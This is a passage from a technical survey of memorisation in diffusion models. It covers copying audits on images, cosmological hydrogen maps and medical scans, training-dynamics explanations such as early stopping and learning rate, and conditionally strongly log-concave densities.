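The zero counts are not equally strong evidence. With 2,000 training images, Majhi and Bagchi compared the samples with all of them, and finding no copies in 500 samples is compatible with a copying rate of up to about 0.6%. With 50,000 training images, they compared the samples with only 2,000. If that network had copied training images in 50 of its 500 samples, spread evenly over the training set, only about two of those copies would have matched an image in the comparison. The zero in the last row therefore rules out heavy copying, but not a rate of a few per cent.

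### Copies of layouts and parts

Counting near-duplicates works for small photographs but misses most of what Stable Diffusion repeats. Majhi and Bagchi generated 1,826 images from MemBench prompts that are supposed to trigger copies of 61 known training images. Only 39 of the results, about 2%, were pixel-level copies, and they came from five training images. Most of the others that resembled their source repeated its layout.

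Similarity in SSCD's feature space can detect a repeated layout, but only with a suitable baseline. Ranking a source image against random images does not work, because the prompt describes the source, so even an entirely new picture will resemble the source more than a random image. This method produced 596 false discoveries among 2,365 control images. Majhi and Bagchi instead scored each suspect and control image by its similarity to the pictures generated from its own caption, then compared the suspects with the controls. With the expected share of false discoveries limited to 5%, 36 of the 61 images were identified as copied.

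The calibrated audit also makes countermeasures look more effective than MemBench's threshold does. Inserting random tokens into the prompt reduces the number of copied images from 39 to 22 by the threshold, and from 36 to 11 in the audit. Adjusting the numerical encoding of the prompt leaves 21 copied images by the threshold and none in the audit. The results differ partly because MemBench counts an image if a single generated picture exceeds the threshold, while the audit uses the median over all pictures from that image's prompts. Occasional copies that remain after a countermeasure ends typical copying can therefore count in MemBench but not in the audit.

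Whether an audit finds copying in Stable Diffusion 2 depends heavily on which photographs the generated pictures are compared with. Many of the captions known to trigger copying in this model come from product photographs that show the same room with different floorings. When Majhi and Bagchi compared each generated picture with the photograph that belonged to its caption, they found no copied image among 164. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 generated pictures closely resembled some photograph in the collection, because the model had learned the room but not the individual floorings.

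*TACO* (2026) distinguishes global memorisation, which reproduces a whole training image, from local memorisation, which reproduces one region while the rest varies from sample to sample. Di and colleagues measure local memorisation by separating foreground from background and comparing each separately. The distinction matters because a copied foreground may be a protected artwork or an identifiable person, while a copied background pattern may be harmless. They applied the method to 500 prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Copies of whole images disappeared under methods that alter the network to prevent copying, but many copied foregrounds remained. They also found that 20 pictures generated from a single prompt could match as many as 17 different training images.

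With natural images, it is hard to define a part and to estimate how often a model that does not copy would repeat one by chance. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* by training on strings from an artificial grammar. Each symbol expands into a pair of symbols according to fixed rules, and after four rounds the string has 16 symbols. The grammar allows 6.4 billion strings, and they trained on 20,000 different ones, so a generated string that matches a training string is almost certainly a copy.

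Half-strings of eight symbols are another matter, since a fair sampler will often hit one that occurs in the training set. Let $f$ be the share of all valid half-strings of a given type that occur in the training set, and suppose the model copies a half-string with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise samples fairly. If it generates $N_g$ half-strings of that type and $N_c$ of them occur in the training set, then

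$$\frac{N_c}{N_g} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{N_c/N_g - f}{1-f}.$$

For example, if the training set covers 20% of the valid half-strings and 28% of the generated ones occur in it, $\lambda$ is 0.1. In the experiments, $\lambda$ rose above zero while whole copies were still too rare to detect, even though the networks were already assembling new strings from halves of training strings. They began by copying half-strings built by the most common rules. The estimate counts every excess match as copying, but some could come from another bias in the generated strings.

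The evidence for this sequence is less direct in photographs. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 celebrity faces from the CelebA collection. Before the network began to copy, its pictures shifted towards faces with common combinations of attributes. This resembles the behaviour on strings, but the researchers did not match parts of generated faces to parts of particular training faces.

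Garnier-Brun and colleagues found a related drift on CelebA by a different method. They trained networks on sets of 1,024 small greyscale images of faces, with no images shared between sets, and had each network generate faces from the same noise. Early in training, the networks produced almost the same faces. Later their outputs diverged, and each network's faces took on features of its own training set. The divergence began while the error on unseen faces was still falling, when developers normally consider it safe to keep training. Throughout, the one-third rule classified fewer than 0.1% of the samples as copies.

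Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, find a similar asymmetry in pretrained ImageNet models, which remove noise better from training images than from unseen ones. The gap is largest at intermediate noise levels and grows with training time and model size. They call this structural memorisation. It can occur without any generated sample being a copy, so it is closer to overfitting than to the copying measured by counting near-duplicates. The difference may matter little for privacy, but it matters a good deal when judging a guarantee against copying, because a model can satisfy the guarantee and still remove noise better from its training images.

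### Hydrogen maps and the density of matter

In scientific data, copying can do harm even when privacy is not a concern. Pan and Kern (2026), in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, measured how it affects estimates of the density of matter in the universe. Their data are maps of neutral hydrogen from CAMELS, a large collection of cosmological simulations run with different parameter values. Each map is a slice of 128 × 128 pixels through a simulated volume. They trained networks of three sizes on between 64 and 32,768 maps, then tested separately whether the generated maps are new, whether their simple statistics agree with those of real maps, and whether one can recover the matter density from them.

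To measure novelty, they reduce each map to its main components of variation and find the largest cosine similarity between each generated map and any training map. The threshold is the similarity that only 5% of training maps exceed when compared with their nearest neighbour among the other training maps. The novelty score $G$ is the share of generated maps below this threshold, so maps that resemble the training set no more than its members resemble one another would score about 0.95. The threshold may be somewhat lenient, because the larger training sets contain several slices of the same simulated volume, which can resemble each other.

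$G$ rises abruptly with the number of training maps. For the middle-sized network, it is 0.338 with 512 maps and 1 with 1,024. For the largest network, it rises from 0.174 to 0.836 over the same range, so a larger network needs more maps before it stops copying. Every network trained for 200,000 steps of 32 maps each, which amounts to 100,000 passes through a training set of 64 maps but only about 195 through one of 32,768. As with CIFAR-10, part of the rise in $G$ may come from repeating each map fewer times.

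Physicists often validate generated fields with two simple statistics, the histogram of pixel values and the power spectrum, which measures how much of a map's variation occurs at each spatial scale. Guth and colleagues did so for their own models. Pan and Kern's middle-sized network passed both tests when trained on 64 maps, although its output consisted almost entirely of copies. The median pixel similarity between a generated map and its nearest training map was 0.9997. With 256 training maps it was still 0.994, and the statistics again agreed well.

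Like the image metrics that Marion and Wu tracked, the histogram and power spectrum cannot detect copying, because a copy shares both with its original. Agreement became worse with 1,024 maps, when copying had stopped, so someone who chose a model by its power spectrum alone could have preferred one that copied. Agreement improved again with 4,096 and 32,768 maps.

To test the recovery of the matter density, Pan and Kern trained separate diffusion models that take cosmological parameters as input and generate matching maps. They generated 64 maps for each of 32 parameter settings, which came from simulations kept out of training. A second network, trained on real maps, estimated the matter density from every generated map. For each setting, the middle 68% of the 64 estimates forms an interval. If these intervals had the right coverage, they would contain the requested density for about 22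 of the 32 settings. For real maps, the intervals contained the true density somewhat more often than that.

| Source of the maps | Settings with the true density inside the 68% interval, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Model trained on 64 maps | 9 |
| Model trained on 1,024 maps | 15 |
| Model trained on 4,096 maps | 25 |
| Model trained on 32,768 maps | 24 |
| Real simulations | 27 |

At the 95% level, the intervals from the 64-map model contained the true density for 16 settings, compared with all 32 for real maps.

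The copier fails because its maps vary too little. Universes with the same matter density still differ in where their galaxies and gas happen to form, so the estimates from real maps vary too. The copier's 64 maps for one setting are nearly the same training map, so the second network gives nearly the same estimate for each. Pan and Kern found intervals about 2.5 times narrower than for real maps. The copier's maps also have the matter density of their training simulation, which is not exactly the requested one.

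If errors are Gaussian and a correct 68% interval shrinks by a factor of 2.5 around the same centre, it contains the true value 31% of the time, or for about 10 settings in 32. The intervals from real maps were wider than necessary, so after the same shrinking they would contain the true value for about 14. The misses that shrinking does not explain probably come from intervals centred on the wrong training map.

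The average error does not show any of this. The median estimate from the copier was off by only 0.001 relative to real maps, because intervals that were too high and too low balanced out. People usually check averages first, and here the model would have looked unbiased and precise. Trusting that precision is the same mistake as treating a million events copied from 1,000 as independent, except that the error bar is now on a cosmological parameter. Changing how strongly the model follows the requested parameters did not help. At every strength Pan and Kern tried, the 68% intervals contained the true density for at most 17 settings.

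With 1,024 training maps, the model no longer copies, but its intervals still fail for a different reason. The generated maps lack about a third of the variation at large scales, and their pixel histogram deviates further from that of real maps than at any other training-set size tested. When the true matter density is high, the second network underestimates it from these maps. The 68% intervals contain the true value for 15 settings and the 95% intervals for 19. The middle-sized network without parameter inputs has a perfect novelty score at this training-set size. Novel but inaccurate samples are therefore a practical risk, not only a feature of extreme cases such as Gaussian noise, and a check for copies would not detect them.

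With 4,096 or more training maps, the 68% intervals are close to those for real maps. With 32 settings, the differences between 24, 25 and 27 are small enough to be chance. At the 95% level, the model trained on 32,768 maps still does worse than real simulations.

Pan and Kern limit their conclusions to one family of simulations, one kind of map and one parameter, with a single training set for each configuration. They focused on the matter density because the second network estimates it well, explaining 90% of its variance in real maps. The network explains 68% of the variance in the parameter that describes how strongly matter clusters, and at most 42% in those that describe the effects of stars and black holes. The test is also simpler than a full analysis, since the intervals measure only the spread of one network's estimates. This hardly affects the main result, because the copier and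 the real simulations went through the same procedure.

### A weak test on turbulence

Most scientific papers that use diffusion models do not test them this thoroughly. In *Turbulence Scaling from Deep Learning Diffusion Generative Models*, Whittaker, Janik and Oz (2024) trained a network with 282 million parameters on 5,000 snapshots of two-dimensional turbulence. To check for copying, they generated 16 samples and computed the pixelwise cosine distance from each sample to every training snapshot. They concluded that the model generates new flows, because the distances clustered around 1, the value for unrelated images, and the closest pair looked clearly different.

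The clustering is not evidence of novelty. An exact copy of one snapshot would be at distance zero from that snapshot and near 1 from the other 4,999, and the zero would be easy to miss in a histogram. The closest pair does show that none of the 16 samples was an exact copy, but a model that copies 17% of the time could also produce 16 samples with no copies.

The distance measure can miss shifted copies, which matters especially for turbulence. The simulation has periodic boundaries, so a flow shifted sideways is as valid as the original and has the same power spectrum, yet its pixel distance from the original can be near 1. Whittaker and colleagues did not check for shifts. They also tested a version of the model trained without the rotated and mirrored snapshots they normally used. They intended this to make copying more likely, but the check therefore does not directly cover the usual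 version.

Heavy copying may still be unlikely here, because the standard training run passed through the data only 50 times, while the CIFAR-10 runs that copied made thousands of passes. A better test would need several hundred samples, a comparison over all shifts, and held-out snapshots from separate simulations. Separate simulations are important because the 5,000 snapshots came from only ten simulations, and snapshots from the same simulation may resemble each other.

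### Copies of medical scans

Hospitals hope to protect patients' privacy by sharing generated scans instead of real ones, but a generated scan that copies a real one would defeat that purpose. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) used four collections of scans to train latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed scan and then decode it. The team generated as many scans as there were in each training set. To find copies, they used a network that recognises a scan despite rotation, flipping or changes in contrast. The ranges in the table cover two model designs.

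| Collection | Training scans | Share of training scans copied | Share of generated scans that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT, small 3D regions | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI, 3D | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI, 3D | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-ray, 2D | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

Dar and colleagues set the similarity threshold for a copy so that, for 95% of the training scans, the closest scan in a separate validation set fell below it. About 5% of training scans would therefore count as copied even without copying. For the coronary and knee scans, the figure could reach roughly 20%, because there were about four times as many generated scans as validation scans, and so more opportunities for a chance match. The measured shares of copied scans are well above these levels. A person also labelled pairs of training and generated scans to check the detector. Judged against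 those labels, it found 81% to 100% of the copies and cleared 86% to 95% of the new scans, depending on the collection and model.

Many of these copies are inexact. The generated knee scans preserved the overall anatomy of a training scan, but the fine details were noisy or blurred. This might count as partial copying in an image library, but in a medical scan the anatomy alone could be enough to identify the patient.

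Other types of generator gave mixed results. A model that combines a transformer with an autoencoder copied 40% to 58% of the training scans in the three 3D collections. On X-rays, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to generate images that a second network misclassifies as real, produced reasonable images with no copies. But radiologists preferred the images from the diffusion model, which did copy, so a comparison based on image quality alone would have favoured it.

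Aydin and colleagues found even more copying in head CT scans of patients with brain haemorrhages. They trained a latent diffusion model on 774 scans, two from each of 387 patients, one taken at admission and the other within the following day. Two experts compared each of 50 generated scans with its closest training scan and judged 45 to be copies. Based on their ratings, a threshold on the distance ratio perfectly separated the copies from the other scans, and it flagged 905 of 1,000 further scans. The same procedure failed on a GAN trained on scans of brain arteries. The experts found five copies among 50 generated scans, but no threshold on any of the measures separated these from the rest.

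More than half of the X-ray model's outputs were copies, even though it was trained on 10,000 images, while Majhi and Bagchi's network almost stopped copying when trained on 1,000 photographs. The two studies define a copy differently, so these figures are not directly comparable. But Dar and colleagues also compared conditions within their own experiments, and found that smaller networks, larger training sets and randomly altered training scans reduced copying, while training for too long increased it.

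## What keeps trained networks from copying

In the experiments on medical scans, training for too long led to more copying. In 2025, two groups independently found that the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

### Copying starts later with more data

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that process an image at several resolutions. The training sets contained between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces from CelebA. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 faces and counted copies by the one-third rule. A network with 4 million parameters reached its best FID after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which gives:

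| Training images | Steps until image quality peaks | Steps until copying begins |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 310,000 |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 2.5 million |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

A developer who stops training after image quality peaks but before copying begins gets good new faces. With fewer than about 330 training images, copying begins before image quality peaks, so no such stopping point exists.

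Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in much larger networks. These had 500 million parameters and were trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs, which gave them at least ten parameters for every number in the training set. After 262,144 training steps, copies made up 1% of the samples with the largest training set and up to 100% with the smaller ones. When they stopped training on 16,384 images at the onset of copying, the network had an FID of 5.4 and a copy rate of 0%. The proportionality also held when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, and for a text model trained on 64 to 1,024 short passages from Wikipedia.

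A developer cannot tell from the law when to stop training, because the number of steps per image varies widely. In the CIFAR-10 runs, copying with 16,384 images had begun by step 262,144, so it took at most 16 steps per image, compared with 300 for the faces. This is likely due in part to the optimiser. Favero and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, while Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the faces with plain gradient descent with momentum. When Bonnaire and colleagues used Adam on synthetic data, they found the same two timescales, but both were far shorter.

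Favero and colleagues also trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and used both to generate images from the same noise. The two networks produced nearly identical faces until copying began. In the similar experiment by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, the networks' outputs began to diverge earlier, while the error on unseen faces was still falling. Stopping training before the first copies appear may therefore not remove all influence of the particular training set.

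Networks trained on more images start copying later, even when each image is seen equally often. A network with a smaller training set usually sees each image more often in the same number of steps. Bonnaire and colleagues removed this difference by using the whole training set at every step, and copying still began later with more images. Favero and colleagues found that copying began after nearly the same number of steps with small batches as with the full training set.

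On CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu found that as they raised the batch size from 16 to 128 images, the number of steps before copying fell in inverse proportion, so copying began after about the same number of passes through the data. If this scaling continued until the batch was the full training set, the number of steps before copying would not depend on $n$, contrary to what Bonnaire and colleagues observed. The studies used different networks and optimisers, and Marion and Wu's largest batch was only a sixteenth of their smallest training set, but no experiment has resolved the conflict. A developer who changes the batch size therefore cannot rely on an old stopping time, whether it was measured in steps or passes.

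### Why networks learn individual examples last

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two times with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It computes $k$ random features of a noisy input and combines them linearly:

$$s_A(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,A\,\phi\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $W$ is a fixed random matrix, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and training changes only $A$. The target is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so the true score is linear.

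The loss is quadratic in $A$, so gradient descent acts separately along each eigenvector of a $k\times k$ matrix, the average of $\phi\phi^{\mathsf T}$ over the noisy training examples. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the remaining error decays exponentially, over a time proportional to $k/(d\,\sigma_t^2\lambda)$. Large eigenvalues therefore mean fast learning. If $k$ is much larger than $n$, and $n$ much larger than $d$, the eigenvalues form three groups:

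| Number of directions | Order of the eigenvalues | Learning time | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | $k/d$ | does not depend on $n$ | the linear part, which includes the true score |
| $n$ | $k/n$ | proportional to $n/d$ | corrections for individual training examples |
| $k-n-d$ | 1 | irrelevant | nothing that affects the training or test loss |

The factor $n$ comes from averaging. Noisy versions of one example share nonlinear features that other examples lack, but each example contributes only $1/n$ of the average. The eigenvalue for a direction specific to one example is therefore proportional to $1/n$, and the time needed to learn it is proportional to $n$. The target here is a Gaussian, which is log-concave, so log-concavity does not remove this second stage of learning.

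The calculation predicts when the training and test losses separate, which marks the start of overfitting. It does not model the sampler, so it does not predict when copies appear. In the face experiments, copies appeared some time after the losses had separated.

Favero and colleagues derive a related bound for regression with any kernel that depends only on the distance $r$ between two inputs and falls off like $r^\nu$ at short distances. At low noise, the empirical score differs from the true score mainly by a strong pull towards each training example. They prove that the slowest part of this pull takes a time of order at least $n/\sigma^{\nu}$ to learn. Halving the noise level therefore quadruples the bound for random features, where $\nu$ is 2, and doubles it for a common type of very wide network, where $\nu$ is 1. The bound covers only the slowest part, so a network may learn some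 of the pull earlier.

### Steps too large for the copying solution

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Wu, Marion and colleagues argue in *Taking a Big Step* that a large learning rate keeps a network from settling at the exact solution. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so the parameters overshoot by more each time and move away from the minimum.

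The copying solution is such a sharp minimum because the empirical score is jagged at low noise, as in the example with training points at −1 and +1. Wu and colleagues prove their result for one-dimensional data and two-layer networks. If training settles stably at a low loss, the total change in the slope of the learned score, weighted toward the middle of the data, is at most about $1/(2\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Fitting the empirical score almost exactly requires a total change of order $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. So when the noise is low enough, any learning rate above a threshold proportional to $\sigma^2$ keeps the network from getting arbitrarily close to the empirical score.

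The guaranteed gap in the loss depends on how large the network's weights may become. With the limit that Wu and colleagues suggest, which is large enough for the network to represent the empirical score, the gap shrinks like $\sigma^{20}$. By Pidstrigach's theorem, a model whose score has bounded error still copies. The result therefore rules out the exact solution but does not by itself rule out copying.

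The experiments suggest a stronger effect than the theorem guarantees. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on ten points in the plane. At a learning rate of 0.05, its samples lay close to the training points, but at a learning rate of 2, they resembled a Gaussian fitted to those points. A score whose slope can hardly change is nearly linear, and a linear score generates a Gaussian. This did no harm because the target was also Gaussian, but if the target had more structure, the samples would lose it. Wu and colleagues say that their results do not guarantee better samples.

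On CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu varied the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-4}$, close to the point where training diverges. Larger rates improved the best fidelity reached before copying began. They also delayed copying, measured by the distance the steps covered, but had little effect once it had started. The argument about sharp minima concerns where training ends, so it does not explain a benefit that appears earlier in training.

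### Network size and local connections

A network with too few parameters cannot represent the empirical score, however long it trains. In the random-feature model, this happens when $n$ exceeds $k$, which means the training set contains more numbers than the network has trainable weights. The same limit may apply in the largest face experiment, where the training and test losses were still close after 11 million steps. The training set there contained about eight times as many numbers as the network had parameters.

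In networks large enough to copy, size mainly affects how fast they train. Bonnaire and colleagues varied the width of their U-Nets, which had from 1 to 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved both the training time needed to generate good images and the time until copying began, so the smallest training set with a safe window stayed about the same. This may be why the largest of Pan and Kern's networks needed more hydrogen maps to avoid copying, because they trained all sizes for the same number of steps and a larger network gets further in each step. Favero and colleagues' results show that even a large network can generate new images if training stops in time.

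*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, 2023) also finds that size matters. Guth and Mallat, two of its four authors, also proposed conditional strong log-concavity. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks to convergence on training sets with no images in common. Networks that were small relative to their training sets learned the same score, while networks that were too large copied their own training images. Two networks trained on separate data cannot produce the same output by copying their training images.

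Two networks that agree may still be making the same mistakes. Favero and colleagues saw this with strings from an artificial grammar. Two networks, each trained on 1,024 different strings, learned almost the same score before they began to copy. Neither had learned the grammar's deeper rules, which would have required about ten times as many strings.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to the architecture. They think convolutional networks tend to remove noise using oscillating patterns that follow the contours of the image. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this for convolutional networks but finds that transformers do not appear to have the same tendency. Favero and colleagues' text model, a transformer, also generated new text before it began to copy, so these patterns are unlikely to be the general reason networks produce new samples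 before they copy.

Kamb and Ganguli, whose work Marion and Wu summarise, emphasise instead that convolutional networks are local and apply the same weights at every position. A network that computes each pixel from a small patch around it can compare patches with the training images, but not whole pictures. One part of a generated face may then move towards one training face and another part towards a different one, so that the whole is new even if each part is a copy. A deep U-Net is less local, because its lower-resolution layers combine information from large parts of the image.

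Convolutional networks and transformers both have sparse connections, meaning that each neuron receives only a small part of the input. *What Architectural Inductive Bias Makes Diffusion Models Succeed?* (ICML 2026) proves that sparse connections make copying strictly harder than full connections do, because gradient descent then depends on the geometry of small patches instead of that of the whole input. Sparse connections do not rule out copying, since the U-Nets in the face and CIFAR-10 experiments did eventually copy.

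### Overfitting without copying

Overfitting and copying went together in most of these experiments, but Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues show that they do not have to. They analyse very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, so that training reduces to regression with a fixed kernel. They set the number of examples proportional to the dimension and use a separate model for each noise level.

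Suppose the model has to predict minus the noise in one direction, given by a unit vector $v$, so the correct answer is $-\langle v,z\rangle$. On a noisy version of training example $x_i$, its output is approximately

$$\langle w,\; e^{-t}x_i+\sigma_t z\rangle + b_i .$$

The vector $w$ is the same for all inputs, while $b_i$ is a correction that acts only near example $i$. Training can bring the loss close to zero by setting $w=-v/\sigma_t$. The noise term is then correct, and the remaining error is $-e^{-t}\langle v,x_i\rangle/\sigma_t$, which $b_i$ cancels. At a new point, no correction cancels the error, so the model treats the whole input as noise.

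For example, with a standard Gaussian target at $t=0.2$, noise makes up 33% of the variance. The best possible predictor has a mean squared error of 0.67 per coordinate, and always predicting zero gives 1. On new data, the overfitted model has an error of about 2.0. The empirical score has an error of about 4.1, twice as large, because it also moves the point towards an unrelated training example.

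The model passes through three phases:

| Training time | Training loss | Behaviour at a new point | Generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| of order $d$ | falling | linear denoiser based on the covariance of the training set | Gaussian |
| a higher power of $d$ | close to zero | treats the whole input as noise | Gaussian, proved for the start of this phase |
| longer than any power of $d$ | at its minimum | moves towards the nearest training example | copies |

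The sampler does not copy in the second phase because it almost never comes near a training example. In high dimensions, its paths stay nearly perpendicular to all the examples, while the corrections $b_i$ act only in narrow regions around them. The samples are new but poor, because they depend on the target only through its mean and covariance. A model of photographs, for example, would generate Gaussian textures. If the network overfitted at every noise level, even the covariance would be lost. The score would then be $-x/\sigma_t^2$, which is the score for a dataset of only zeros, and the samples would shrink towards the mean of the data.

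Real networks learn more than a covariance. The analysis leaves out weights that change substantially, local connections, and data close to a low-dimensional surface, all of which may help them. But overfitting without copying is not confined to this model, since Kaiser and Kollmann also found it in ImageNet networks.

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues assume that the target satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, the property that makes strong log-concavity useful in a learned model. Sufficiently long training still ends in copying even though the target has this property. Until then, the slow learning of the corrections and the distance between the sampler's paths and the training examples prevent copying.

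### Early stopping with large and small datasets

Marion and Wu tested several of these explanations in one set of experiments on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of images from 2,048 to 16,384, the number of parameters from 3 million to 201 million, the batch size, and the learning rate. They took copying to begin when the training and test losses separated, and measured fidelity by the sliced Wasserstein distance.

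| Change | Onset of copying, in steps | Best fidelity before the onset |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | later, in proportion | better |
| Larger network | earlier | better |
| Larger batches | earlier, in inverse proportion | worse |
| Larger learning rate | later than proportional scaling predicts | better |

More data and a larger network both improve fidelity, but they have opposite effects on copying. The ratio of parameters to examples therefore cannot explain both results.

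Marion and Wu found that the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. They had expected it to fall until copying began and then rise. Between the two falls, the training loss was already low, but the generated images were far from the target distribution. The pattern was the same whether they compared the samples with training images or with test images, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. They split the loss by noise level to look for a cause but found none. The pattern did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

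Double descent makes it risky to choose a stopping time from image quality alone. A developer may stop too early when quality worsens, or wait for it to improve again and end up with a model that copies. The gap between training and test loss is a better warning, and in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments it appeared before the first copies did. Measuring it requires held-out examples, which are hard to spare when the dataset is small.

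Marion and Wu think early stopping and the linear law largely explain why large models do not copy. At 300 steps per image, a network with a million training images would begin to copy only after 300 million steps. They conjecture that in most practical cases the training budget runs out first, and suggest that researchers study what networks learn before copying begins.

This is convincing for typical images, but less so for repeated ones. In the kernel argument, the time to learn an example is proportional to $n$ because each example has a weight of $1/n$. An image that occurs 100 times has a weight of $100/n$, so the network should learn it about 100 times sooner. This fits what Carlini and colleagues found, that repeated images were easier to extract. But they also extracted images that were not repeated, which this does not explain, so even a very large training set does not guarantee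 that an individual image will not be copied.

Scientific and medical datasets are often small enough for copying to begin within an ordinary training run. Both of the CT collections that models copied heavily had fewer than 1,000 training scans. Pan and Kern trained for 200,000 steps. If copying begins after 300 steps per example, a run of that length can produce copying with up to 667 examples, and their middle-sized network stopped copying at a training set size between 512 and 1,024 maps. The agreement is partly luck, because the number of steps per example varies so much, but it shows that a normal training run can last long enough for copying to begin with datasets of this size.

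Stopping training earlier helps only if the network has learned enough by then. Favero and colleagues tested this with a grammar whose rules take about 4,096 strings to learn. With at least that many training strings, the network produced mostly valid new strings before it began to copy. With fewer, its strings became valid only as they became copies, so no stopping time gave strings that were both new and reliably valid. Natural data have no such sharp threshold, but Pan and Kern's model had a similar problem when trained on 1,024 maps, because it no longer copied but its maps were still too inaccurate for estimating the density of matter.

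## Conditional strong log-concavity and its guarantees

Early stopping does not help when a dataset is so small that the network starts copying before it has learned the target. Guth and colleagues instead replace the single large network with a product of simple densities that have explicit energies and comparatively few parameters, and they prove bounds on the learning and sampling errors.

Guth and colleagues require strong log-concavity only for the distribution of fine details given the coarser structure. Requiring it of the whole density would exclude any density with separate peaks. The density of a magnet's states, for example, has two peaks because the magnet can point mostly up or mostly down.

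### Coarse parts and details

The construction splits each data point repeatedly. It starts with $x_0=x$, a list of $d$ numbers. Step $j$ splits $x_{j-1}$ into a coarser part and a detail,

$$x_j = G_j x_{j-1}, \qquad \bar x_j = \bar G_j x_{j-1},$$

where the rows of the matrices $G_j$ and $\bar G_j$ together form an orthonormal basis. The split therefore loses nothing, and $x_{j-1}=G_j^{\mathsf T}x_j+\bar G_j^{\mathsf T}\bar x_j$ restores the original.

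For example, the first step of a standard wavelet transform splits an image of 128 × 128 pixels into a coarse image of 64 × 64 pixels and 12,288 detail coefficients. The second step splits the coarse image into one of 32 × 32 pixels and 3,072 more coefficients. After seven steps, the coarse part is a single number proportional to the average brightness. Guth and colleagues also continue until one number is left.

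An orthogonal change of coordinates preserves volumes, so the density splits by the ordinary chain rule of probability:

$$p(x) = p(x_J)\;p(\bar x_J\,|\,x_J)\;p(\bar x_{J-1}\,|\,x_{J-1})\cdots p(\bar x_1\,|\,x_1).$$

This identity holds for every density and every choice of projections. Models that generate an image pixel by pixel use the special case where each detail is one pixel. To generate an image from the general form, one draws $x_J$, draws the detail $\bar x_J$ given $x_J$, combines them into $x_{J-1}$, and repeats the last two steps at each following level until the full image is formed.

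A density is conditionally strongly log-concave (CSLC) if the distribution of each detail given the coarser part $x_j$ is strongly log-concave for every value of $x_j$. This means that for fixed $x_j$, the energy of the detail has curvature between two positive constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The definition allows these constants to vary with $x_j$, but the theorems require the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all values of $x_j$.

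Conditional strong log-concavity does not restrict $p(x_J)$, which can have any number of peaks. If $x_J$ were the whole image, every density would satisfy the condition, so it is a meaningful restriction only when the coarse part is small.

A strongly log-concave density is CSLC for any choice of projections, because fixing or averaging out some coordinates keeps the curvature within the same bounds. However, a CSLC density need not be strongly log-concave.

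### An example with two pixels

Take an image with two pixels, $x[1]$ and $x[2]$. Let the coarse part be $s=(x[1]+x[2])/\sqrt2$ and the detail $\bar x=(x[2]-x[1])/\sqrt2$, and let the energy be

$$E = 3\bar x^2 + v(x[1]) + v(x[2]), \qquad v(t)=t^4-2t^2.$$

This is a small version of a lattice model from physics. Guth and colleagues illustrate their definition with a similar density. The function $v$ makes pixel values near 1 and −1 more likely, while the term $3\bar x^2$ penalises a difference between the pixels. The energy is −2 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and 0 at the midpoint $(0,0)$. The density therefore has two peaks, each about 7.4 times as high as the density midway between them, so it is not log-concave.

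Written in terms of $s$ and $\bar x$, the energy is

$$E = \Bigl(\tfrac12 s^4-2s^2\Bigr) + (1+3s^2)\,\bar x^2 + \tfrac12\bar x^4 .$$

For fixed $s$, the bracket is a constant, and the curvature along $\bar x$ is $2+6s^2+6\bar x^2$, which is at least 2. The same bound follows without the expansion, because the term $3\bar x^2$ contributes a curvature of 6 and $v''(t)=12t^2-4$ is never below −4. For every $s$, the density of the detail given the coarse part therefore has a single peak, at $\bar x=0$. The two peaks of the joint density appear only in $p(s)$, which has maxima near $s=\pm1.3$.

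Other choices of coarse part and detail fail:

| Coarse part | Detail | Lowest curvature of the detail's energy |
|---|---|---|
| sum of the pixels | difference | 2 |
| one pixel | the other pixel | −1 |
| difference of the pixels | sum | −4 |

If the coordinates are single pixels, the conditional density can have two peaks. For example, given $x[1]=0$, the peaks are at $x[2]=\pm0.5$. If the first coordinate is instead the difference between the two pixels and the second is their sum, the conditional density of the sum given equal pixels has the same two peaks as the joint density.

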